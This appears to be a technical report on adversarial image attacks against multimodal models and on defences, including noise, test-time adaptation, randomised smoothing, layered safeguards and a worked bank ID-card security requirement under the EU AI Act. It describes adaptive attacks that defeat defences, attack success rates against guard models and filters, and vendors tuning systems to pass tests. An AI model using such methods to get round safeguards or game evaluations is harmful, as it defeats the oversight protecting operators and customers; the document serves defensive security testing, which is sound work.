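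Reasoning improved accuracy on unaltered images for every model in the Attack-Bard test, so the main drawback of this defence is the time and computation it takes. The hardening it depends on does lower accuracy on unaltered images. With reasoning, Delta2 scored 9.5 points below ordinary LLaVA on unaltered images and 28.5 points above it on attacked ones, so it is the better choice if more than a quarter of the images are attacks of this kind.

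### Noise and adaptation at run time

A company that can't afford to retrain its model can instead change how it handles incoming images. The simplest method is to add random noise to each image. An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise combination of small changes to pixel values, and noise disrupts that combination while leaving the image's content recognisable.

Malik and colleagues tried this with the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA at 8/255. Noise raised its scores from near zero to about the level of hardened models and hardly affected its performance on unaltered images. It helped because it made an attacked photo's features more like those of the original. Strong noise raised their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. In the most robust model the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could improve it only slightly.

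The researchers then let the attacker adapt by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of each image. The defence still helped considerably, but the researchers state that the gains do not extend to an attacker who fully knows the defence. They recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers who lack that knowledge. A company that uses noise on an open model is therefore relying on the attacker not to work out what it does to incoming images. Averaging also defeated the older defence that randomly resized images, which is another reason for caution.

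Changing the wording of the prompt helped much less. Warning the model that the image might be, or definitely was, under attack helped only slightly against the thorough search unless the encoder was already robust.

*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate defence for CLIP used on its own as an image classifier. The defence gives CLIP a small set of extra input vectors, which it adjusts for each image. It makes 255 randomly cropped or flipped copies of the image and, from these and the original, keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the vectors with one gradient step, to make CLIP's answers on these versions more certain and consistent and to bring CLIP's internal statistics closer to those recorded earlier on ImageNet. It resets the vectors after CLIP answers.

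On average over 11 datasets, CLIP with TAME classified 51.6% of images correctly under a PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 4.5% for ordinary CLIP. TAME's accuracy fell to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Using four adaptation steps instead of one raised accuracy at 4/255 to 28.8%. The evidence goes only up to 4/255, half the strength routinely used to test multimodal models, and most of the protection was already lost at that level.

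Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as having full knowledge of the model, but this attacker alters the image before the adaptation starts. They report no attack that takes the adaptation step into account, as an adaptive attacker would. Their results at 1/255 also contain a warning sign:

| Attack | Ordinary CLIP, accuracy | With TAME, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| CW, another white-box attack | 0.1% | 55.0% |
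| DI, which the paper classes as black-box | 7.1% | 50.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 54.1% |

DI was the weakest attack on ordinary CLIP but the strongest on CLIP with TAME, while AutoAttack, the most thorough of the four, did less damage than plain PGD. Athalye and colleagues are suspicious when an attack without access to the model's weights beats attacks that use them. The gaps are only a few points and prove nothing alone, but they would be expected if the standard attacks were aimed at the wrong target. Until someone attacks the adaptation step, 51.6% is best read as an upper limit on TAME's accuracy at this attack strength.

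Resetting the vectors was essential. When the adaptation carried on from one attacked image to the next without a reset, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 0.14%. Resetting after every 32 images instead of every one raised accuracy by about a percentage point, but it would let an attacker's image affect the answers on other people's images.

TAME adds about 0.17 seconds per image. It scored 63.4% on unaltered images, slightly above the 63.0% of the same vectors without adaptation. That comparison doesn't include ordinary CLIP, so it doesn't show the full loss of accuracy. The tests cover only choosing a label from a list, and Wang and colleagues leave visual question answering to future work.

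### Certified robustness

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certificate rules this out for changes below a certain size by proving that none of them can alter the answer. A well-known way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

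Suppose the noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p. Then no perturbation with a length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

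The proof looks at the worst arrangement of answers that is consistent with p. Only the part of the noise that points in the direction of the perturbation matters. In the worst case, the model gives the winning answer exactly when that part stays below a cutoff, and for this to happen with probability p the cutoff has to be σΦ⁻¹(p). Moving the image a distance r towards the cutoff lowers the probability of the winning answer to

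$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half, so the answer keeps winning, as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

That is 21 times the certified radius. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by only about 0.4 of a colour step, less than an image file can record. The certificate covers a change of up to 148 steps if the attacker alters only one value in the image.

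Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because certifying a length of 12.2 with the same p would require a σ of about 5.2. That is five times the whole colour range, and nothing of the picture would remain. These certificates are sound, but they cover much weaker attacks than the usual tests at 8/255. A model that fails to get a certificate at 8/255 isn't necessarily easy to attack at that strength.

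Even at σ = 0.25, noise with a typical size of 64 colour steps hides fine detail, so the model makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Zaremba and colleagues mention a remedy in which a second network removes the noise before the classifier runs. The system also has to estimate p by running the model on many noisy copies of each image. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it would need the same answer on all of about 690 copies.

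Smoothing is also harder to apply to multimodal models that answer in free text, because the vote needs a short list of possible answers. An operator can directly smooth a model that approves or rejects an invoice. A model that describes a photo may phrase every reply differently, so no single reply would win the vote. The operator could sort the replies into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and vote on the class, but the certificate would then cover only the class and not the details of the reply. Malik, McDonald, Wang and their colleagues measured robustness empirically, so a better attack could still lower any of their figures.

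### Layers that fail together

Since no single defence is enough at 8/255, it is natural to combine several. If one filter lets through 10% of attacks and a second filter also lets through 10%, the two together might seem to let through 1%. This is true only if they fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the general formula for the share of attacks that gets past both:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

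Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each filter on the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures. With a correlation of 0.6, the two filters in the example let through 6.4% of attacks. The second filter removes about a third of the attacks that get past the first, instead of the nine tenths it would remove if the failures were uncorrelated.

Filters around the same model can fail together for several reasons. Some measure properties of that model, so an input that puts it in an unusual state can make them all fail. Some harmful requests are also easier to get through than others, whatever the filter. In the text-only experiments, this difference accounted for most of the correlation between filters. The study couldn't show that the failures of any two of its seven safeguards were more strongly correlated than the results of two runs of the same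 attack on the undefended model. Choosing filters that work in different ways therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

Of the seven safeguards, only a guard model, a separate network that checks requests and replies for harmful content, made a large difference. An attack that adapted to each safeguard succeeded on 74% of attempts against Vicuna with no defence, 72% to 75% with any one of five safeguards, 65% with a sixth, and 3% with the guard model. A second attacker, which rewrote its own prompts and had a thirtieth of the search budget, still got past the guard model 19% of the time.

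A failure rate measured for one filter on its own may also apply only to the attack used in the test. One filter, which looked for improbable text, blocked every request that ended in a string of nonsense from an older attack but none of the requests in fluent English. Its failure rate on the first kind of attack was zero, so an operator who multiplied that rate into an estimate for the whole system would conclude that nothing could get through.

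In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the complete stack than the layers' separate rates predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% those rates predicted. Tests for excessive refusal use requests likely to trigger it, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals. Each layer still adds refusals, and a layer that rewrites the request can change how the next one responds.

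Malik and colleagues found a similar problem with images when they gave one language model two vision encoders, a hardened one and ordinary CLIP. The caption scores below come from the simpler search:

| Encoders | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| Both | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |

Combining CLIP with AdvXL-G gives a model that is as accurate as CLIP on unaltered photos but has almost none of AdvXL-G's robustness. The language model presumably relies on whichever features are most informative in normal use, so an attacker only has to corrupt those. A developer who adds CLIP to recover the accuracy lost to hardening therefore loses most of the protection.

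The result could be quite different if the two encoders belonged to separate models and the system acted only when both models agreed. An attacker would have to mislead both models in the same way with one image. When Malik and colleagues altered photos at 8/255 to fool the CLIP version, the AdvXL-G version still had a caption score of 109.8 on them, almost the same as on unaltered photos. But an attacker could make the models disagree by fooling only the weaker one, so this arrangement protects against wrong actions and makes it easier to stop the system from acting at all.

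### Limits outside the model

An operator can also limit what a fooled model can do. A €50 spending cap on a shopping agent holds whether the attacker changed the product picture by 1 step or by 255. Limits like this don't depend on a perturbation budget, and testers can check them with ordinary software tests. They reduce the harm from each successful attack but not the number of successful attacks, and attackers will adapt to them as they do to filters.

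Restricting the agent's permissions is the most direct way to limit what an attack can do. The agent might be able to buy only from approved sellers, or prepare a payment but not send it. The company has to enforce the restriction in software that the model can't change, because a fooled model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The restriction also blocks legitimate purchases that fall outside it. If 3% of genuine orders cost more than €50, a €50 cap makes the agent fail on those orders even when there is no attack.

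A rate limit on queries does little against transfer attacks. A rate limit on actions is more useful there, but it has to count the right thing. For example, a seller with a doctored product picture can gain one sale from each of many customers without any of them exceeding a personal limit. Capping automatic sales per product picture would limit the damage, though it would also slow sales of genuinely popular products.

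A second sensor helps if the attacker can't easily influence both. The formula for two filters applies here too. Two cameras side by side record the same sticker on a stop sign, so their failures would be highly correlated. A radar that measures distance, or a scale that weighs the object in a robot's hand, doesn't respond to printed colours. In RoboSpoof, more cameras on the same video link wouldn't have helped, but a scale could have shown that the supposed apple weighed as much as a doll.

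The machine also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it has two sensors, each independently wrong 1% of the time, and it stops whenever they disagree, it will stop unnecessarily in about 2% of ordinary cases. An attacker who only wants to stop the machine has to fool just one sensor. Such stops are acceptable for a robot arm that can wait for a technician, but a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause the kind of accident the second sensor was meant to prevent.

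Human confirmation shouldn't depend on spotting signs of tampering, because the people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment missed most of the altered images. A clerk who compares the payment amount with the original order doesn't need to notice anything odd about the invoice, so the comparison works equally well at any perturbation strength.

The expense of confirming purchases is mostly labour. Checking 10,000 purchases a day for ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, so a company will probably ask for confirmation only above a certain amount. If that amount is €500, an attacker who learns of it can submit invoices for €499, so the company also needs to limit how much each supplier can receive per month without a check.

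## What a security requirement has to state

A rule that a payment system must not pay any invoice above €500 without a human check is easy to test, because one unchecked payment of €600 violates it. But no test result clearly contradicts a requirement such as "The model shall be robust." If an attack succeeds, the vendor can reply that the change to the image was unrealistically large, that the attacker knew too much, or that one failure in a thousand still counts as robust. "Robust" is also ambiguous. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use it for resistance to accidental disturbances as well as attacks. A vendor could therefore call a model robust after testing it only with fog and blur.

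A security requirement is a claim about a system that a test can refute. It has to state what must not happen, what the attacker knows and can change, how hard the tester has to try, and how many successful attacks are too many. It also has to state when someone has to repeat the test and what the system does if the model fails.

### The forbidden outcome

Suppose a bank lets people open an account from home by typing in their details and uploading a photo of their identity card. A multimodal model reads the card, and if its reading matches the typed details, the software opens the account. This system meets the four conditions for a high-stakes deployment. Criminals can use accounts in false names to launder money or take out loans, they supply the photo themselves, and the account opens before a person checks it.

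The bank forbids the software to open an account with a name or date of birth that differs from the one on the genuine card in the photo. The testers know what is printed on their cards, and the bank's records show which accounts were opened, so nobody needs a judge model, whose errors would distort the count. Forbidding the model to misread a card would be a worse requirement, because a misreading does little harm if no account is opened, and testers would have to argue about whether a missing accent in a surname counts.

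A system that rejected every applicant would never produce the forbidden outcome. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum success rate for ordinary use, such as at least 97% of honest applicants getting an account without help. Otherwise a vendor could pass by making the system overcautious, much as part of Fable 5's low attack success rate came from empty replies.

### The attacker and the permitted changes

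The bank assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, can run a copy of it and has a genuine card to start from. The testers therefore get the model's weights and the filters' code and settings, but no passwords or cryptographic keys. Most criminals will have less access, but handing over the weights is cheaper than paying testers for months of guesswork, and the vision encoder may be public anyway.

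The live service accepts three photos per card, so the testers may submit three as well. The bank can rely on this limit only if it enforces it. If a criminal can get another three tries by registering with a new phone number, the testers should be allowed to do the same.

Nobody looks at the photos, so the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 has no justification here. The requirement still needs an upper limit, because a large enough change would alter what the card says. Dark print on a pale card might differ from its background by 150 colour steps. Shifting each by 75 steps toward the other could make the print disappear, and larger shifts could write a different name in its place. With a limit of 64/255, a person could still read the true name, so the right answer stays clear. The testers may use any strength up to that limit, and they report results at several strengths to give the bank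 a robustness curve.

An attacker could also put a sticker on the card before photographing it. The bank limits the sticker's area to 5% of the card, or about 230 square millimetres on a standard-size card, and requires the printed details to stay visible. The sticker may have any colours and contain readable text.

Replacing the printed name is forgery and needs its own requirement. A photo of a perfect forgery looks the same as a photo of a genuine card, so no model can tell them apart from the pixels alone. The bank would need other information, such as the digitally signed data on the chip in many identity cards.

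### A minimum for the tester's effort

A tester who makes little effort will probably find nothing, so the requirement sets a minimum effort. The bank asks for at least 20 working days of adapting the attack after the developers freeze the system, and at least 1,000 search steps from each of ten starting points per card. These numbers are illustrative. A real bank would base them on the attack potential of the criminals it expects, and would require much more effort than one attempt takes, because criminals can sell a method that works.

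Testers have to show that their attack works, as well as run a minimum number of steps, because a defence that masks the gradient can make all 10,000 steps useless. The attack should nearly always succeed against an undefended copy of the model and find at least 95% of the failures deliberately planted in a copy of the defended model.

### How many successes are too many

No test can show that an attack never succeeds, so the bank has to decide what success rate it can tolerate. If it expects A attacks a month, loses C on each false account and can bear a monthly loss of B, the highest tolerable rate is

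$$p_{\max}=\frac{B}{AC}$$

If a bank faces 1,000 attacks, loses €5,000 per account and can bear a total loss of €50,000, at most 1% of the attacks can succeed. The number of attacks is the least certain of these figures, because it will rise once criminals hear that the attack works. A cautious bank would assume as many attacks as the largest number of applications that its other controls let through.

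Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The bound for n attempts without a success is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts and no successes.

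An attempt means the full search on one card followed by up to three submissions. The attempts are independent if each uses a different card, drawn at random from the types that the bank accepts. Attacking 30 cards ten times each doesn't give 300 independent attempts, because an attack that fails once on a card will probably fail on it again. In the worst case, the test counts as only 30 attempts, and the bound rises to 9.5%. The testers also need 300 attempts with altered files and another 300 with stickers, because a criminal will choose whichever method works better. If they split 300 attempts evenly between the two, the bound for each is about 2%.

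The bound applies only to the attacker who was tested. The 95% confidence level allows for the chance that the 300 sampled cards were unusually robust, but not for a better attack. MetaSecAlign withstood nearly all fixed attacks but almost no adaptive ones, and repeating the fixed attacks thousands of times wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The planted failures give a rough idea of how much an attack misses. If the attack finds only 60% of them, as the original attack on the multi-scale ensemble did, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%, assuming real failures are no harder to find than planted ones.

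A test that allows no successful attacks can also fail good systems. The three tests below all give a system with a true attack success rate of 1% at most a 5% chance of passing, but they differ in how often they pass better systems.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
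| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

A vendor with a very good system may prefer to pay for the longest test. The bank and the vendor have to choose the test's length before testing starts, because a vendor who can extend the test after a bad result gets extra chances to pass by luck.

### The fallback and the next test

Even a system that passes its tests will sometimes fail, so the requirement has to state what happens then. When the model is unsure or a filter flags a photo, the software asks the applicant to hold the card's chip against a phone or passes the application to a clerk. The testers check these fallbacks too, including how they handle overload. If criminals send 5,000 suspicious photos a day and a clerk needs three minutes for each, reviewing one day's photos takes 250 hours of clerks' time. The applications then have to wait, because if the software approved them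 to clear the queue, attackers could easily get fraudulent applications through by flooding it.

The bank also needs a plan for an attack it discovers afterwards. It should be able to switch off automatic approval within an hour. It should also be able to recheck accounts opened with similar photos, which requires keeping the exact files.

A test result holds only for the version of the system that was tested. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says that a test report isn't evidence if it doesn't name the version. A new model or filter calls for another test, and so does a change in how the software compresses photos, because compression affects which perturbations survive. Even if the system stays the same, it needs a new test when researchers publish a better attack, or when the bank begins to accept a new type of card or raises the amount that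 a new customer can borrow.

With all its parts filled in, the requirement that began as "the model shall be robust" looks like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The software opens an account with a name or date of birth that differs from the one on the genuine card in the photo. |
| Ordinary use | At least 97% of honest applicants get an account without help. |
| Access and knowledge | The attacker has the weights, code and settings but no keys, sees only whether an application succeeds, and may submit three photos per card. |
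| Perturbation strength | The attacker may shift each colour value by 0 to 64 steps, or put a sticker on up to 5% of the card. The printed details stay legible. |
| Attack effort | Independent testers adapt the attack for at least 20 working days after the freeze, search for at least 10,000 steps per card and find at least 95% of planted failures. |
| Success rate | The rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, for files and stickers separately. The parties choose the number of attempts beforehand. |
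| Fallback | Doubtful applications go to a chip check or a clerk, and wait if the queue is full. The bank can stop automatic approval within an hour. |
| Re-test | The bank repeats the test after any change to the model, filters, image processing, accepted cards or account limits, after a successful attack or a relevant new publication, and at least once a year. |

In the shortest test, one false account in 300 attempts would refute the claim, and the vendor could no longer object that the attack was unfair.

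### What the official texts ask

The main binding text in Europe is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (EUR-Lex). Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 15(5) requires them to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes and four other kinds of attack, such as tampering with the training data.

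The article sets neither a perturbation strength nor a tolerated success rate. This is understandable because the law covers many kinds of system, and a limit suitable for photos of identity cards would make no sense for sound. Article 15(2) has the European Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. In the bank's case, it is also unclear whether an applicant counts as an unauthorised third party, because the bank invites applicants to upload photos. A requirement that names the applicant as a possible attacker avoids this question.

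These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone systems by area of use, and the bank would have to check whether its use is on the list.

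The rules will cover a high-risk system already in use on those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An old system can remain outside the rules while attacks on it improve, so an operator who cares about security should also re-test when attacks change.

The missing detail may come from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18282 that is meant to support Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC are two European standards organisations that work together on AI. The draft's testing chapter has separate clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and events in a system's life that trigger tests, so it covers several of the same parts as the bank's requirement. According to its scope, the draft will provide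 objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" but does not quantify "small". A conspicuous sticker might not fit that definition, though it would fit the draft's broader term "model evasion", which covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use other measures instead, provided they justify this in the technical documentation. A buyer should ask to see that justification, because it may explain why the provider left out an expensive defence. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

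The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. In June, the catalogue page for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gave a publication date of 12 January 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard had been published by then and the rest were still in development.

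Comments may not change the first edition of prEN 18282 much. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote if the enquiry goes well and leaves the comments for the next version. If the committee uses this procedure, anyone who asked for stricter acceptance criteria will have to wait. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the standards process has also raised concerns about openness.

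According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities presume that a system built to a published standard complies with the law only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and had it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The quality-management standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect about three months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January would be usable by the spring of 2027, well before the first deadline.

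Another European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is already available and covers AI systems in general, including generative ones. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), links it to no EU directive or regulation, so following it doesn't by itself show compliance with the AI Act. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by a company that sells security testing, explains that developers have to test a system before release and operators have to test it again before deployment, including under attack. HackerOne's description of these duties includes no perturbation strength or pass mark. The operator's test is still valuable, because only the bank knows its account limits and how its clerks handle doubtful cases.

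The American text, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2), instead provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. Its taxonomy classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps in describing the attacker in a requirement, but the report sets no pass mark. NIST plans to update it every year, so a contract that borrows its terms should name the edition.

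A bank that wrote "complies with Article 15(5)" or "tested to EN 304 223" into a purchase contract would still have to specify the perturbation strength and the tolerated attack success rate.

### Whether any system could pass

Vendors may object that no current model could meet such a requirement, and that it would therefore amount to a ban. Published results support their claim about models, because attacks well below the bank's limit of 64/255 often succeeded against hardened models and leading commercial ones. NIST warns of significant limits to current defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, and has asked researchers for better ones.

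But the requirement applies to the whole system, so a system with a weak model could still pass. If the software also compares the typed details with the signed data on the card's chip, an attacker who fools the model still doesn't get an account. The bank may then need the model only to help customers fill in the form.

The objection is stronger when the alternative is no better. Clerks miss altered cards too, and the bank can measure how many by giving them the same 300 cards. If clerks let 3% through, rejecting a system that lets 2% through would make the bank less safe, at least at first. But a fair comparison must account for the model's failures being easier to repeat than a tired clerk's.

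If no system passes, the bank should not lower the perturbation limit just so that one does. The 64/255 limit is based on what an attacker can do with the photo, which doesn't change when a vendor fails the test. The bank can accept a higher attack success rate if it reduces the loss from each successful attack, since the tolerable rate depends on that loss.

### Tuning to the test

Anyone who publishes a fixed threshold should expect developers to aim for it. A vendor who knows that the test stops at 64/255 can train against attacks of exactly that strength and ignore everything else. The old jailbreak templates probably lost their value in a similar way. Keeping the threshold secret is a poor solution, because the vendor wouldn't know what to build and couldn't dispute an unfair result.

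The bank can publish the limits and leave the attacks unspecified. The testers design their attack after the vendor has frozen the system, so the vendor can't train against it, and the testers use cards that the vendor has never seen. They can also test a few strengths above the 64/255 limit, such as 80/255 and 96/255, without counting the results towards a pass or fail. A sudden collapse in performance just above the limit would suggest that the vendor had tuned the system to the test.

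A vendor can also exploit a fixed threshold by retaking the test. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the version with 300 attempts. If the vendor can take that test ten times with fresh cards and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The vendor should have to report every result and explain what changed between tests.

These measures make results less comparable between vendors, because testers may attack one system more skilfully than another. A bank choosing between two systems can reduce this problem by giving the same team equal time to attack each, but that team may still be better at attacking one defence than the other. Some tuning to the threshold is welcome if, for example, training against changes of up to 64 steps makes the system resist them in real use.

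### After a failed test

Suppose 12 of the 300 attacks with altered files succeed. The estimated success rate is 4%, and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6.4%, far above the 1% the bank wanted.

The bank could narrow the system's task. If 11 of the 12 successes involved an old type of identity card, it could send those cards to clerks and let the system handle only newer ones. It would then need a new test with fresh cards to show that the narrower system is safe. If newer cards made up 200 of the 300, the one remaining success gives a bound of about 2.4%, and the true figure could be higher still because the bank chose which cards to exclude after seeing the results.

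The bank could also limit what a new account can do. If the software prevents losses above €500 until the customer has visited a branch, the tolerable success rate rises from 1% to 10%, and a system with a bound of 6.4% is good enough. This assumes that the number of attacks stays at 1,000 a month. At 2,000, the tolerable rate falls to 5% and the system fails again. A cap on the bank's losses may also do little for other people who are harmed, such as the person whose name is on the false account.

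Adding a check, such as reading the chip, can reduce the number of false accounts. The testers then have to attack the system with the check in place, because an attacker will look for a way around it, for instance by claiming that the chip is broken. If the software then relies on the photo alone, the check protects only against attackers who don't know about this exception.

If none of this is enough, the bank shouldn't deploy the system. It can keep paying its clerks and be no worse off than before. Not deploying is also the right choice when a single successful attack would be intolerable. If the same model controlled the door to a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, an attack success rate of 1% would be far too high, and no spending cap would help.

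A bank that decides to wait might run the model alongside its clerks without letting it approve anything. This would reveal the model's ordinary mistakes, such as trouble with worn cards, but would provide almost no evidence about attacks, because criminals have no reason to attack a model whose decisions don't count.
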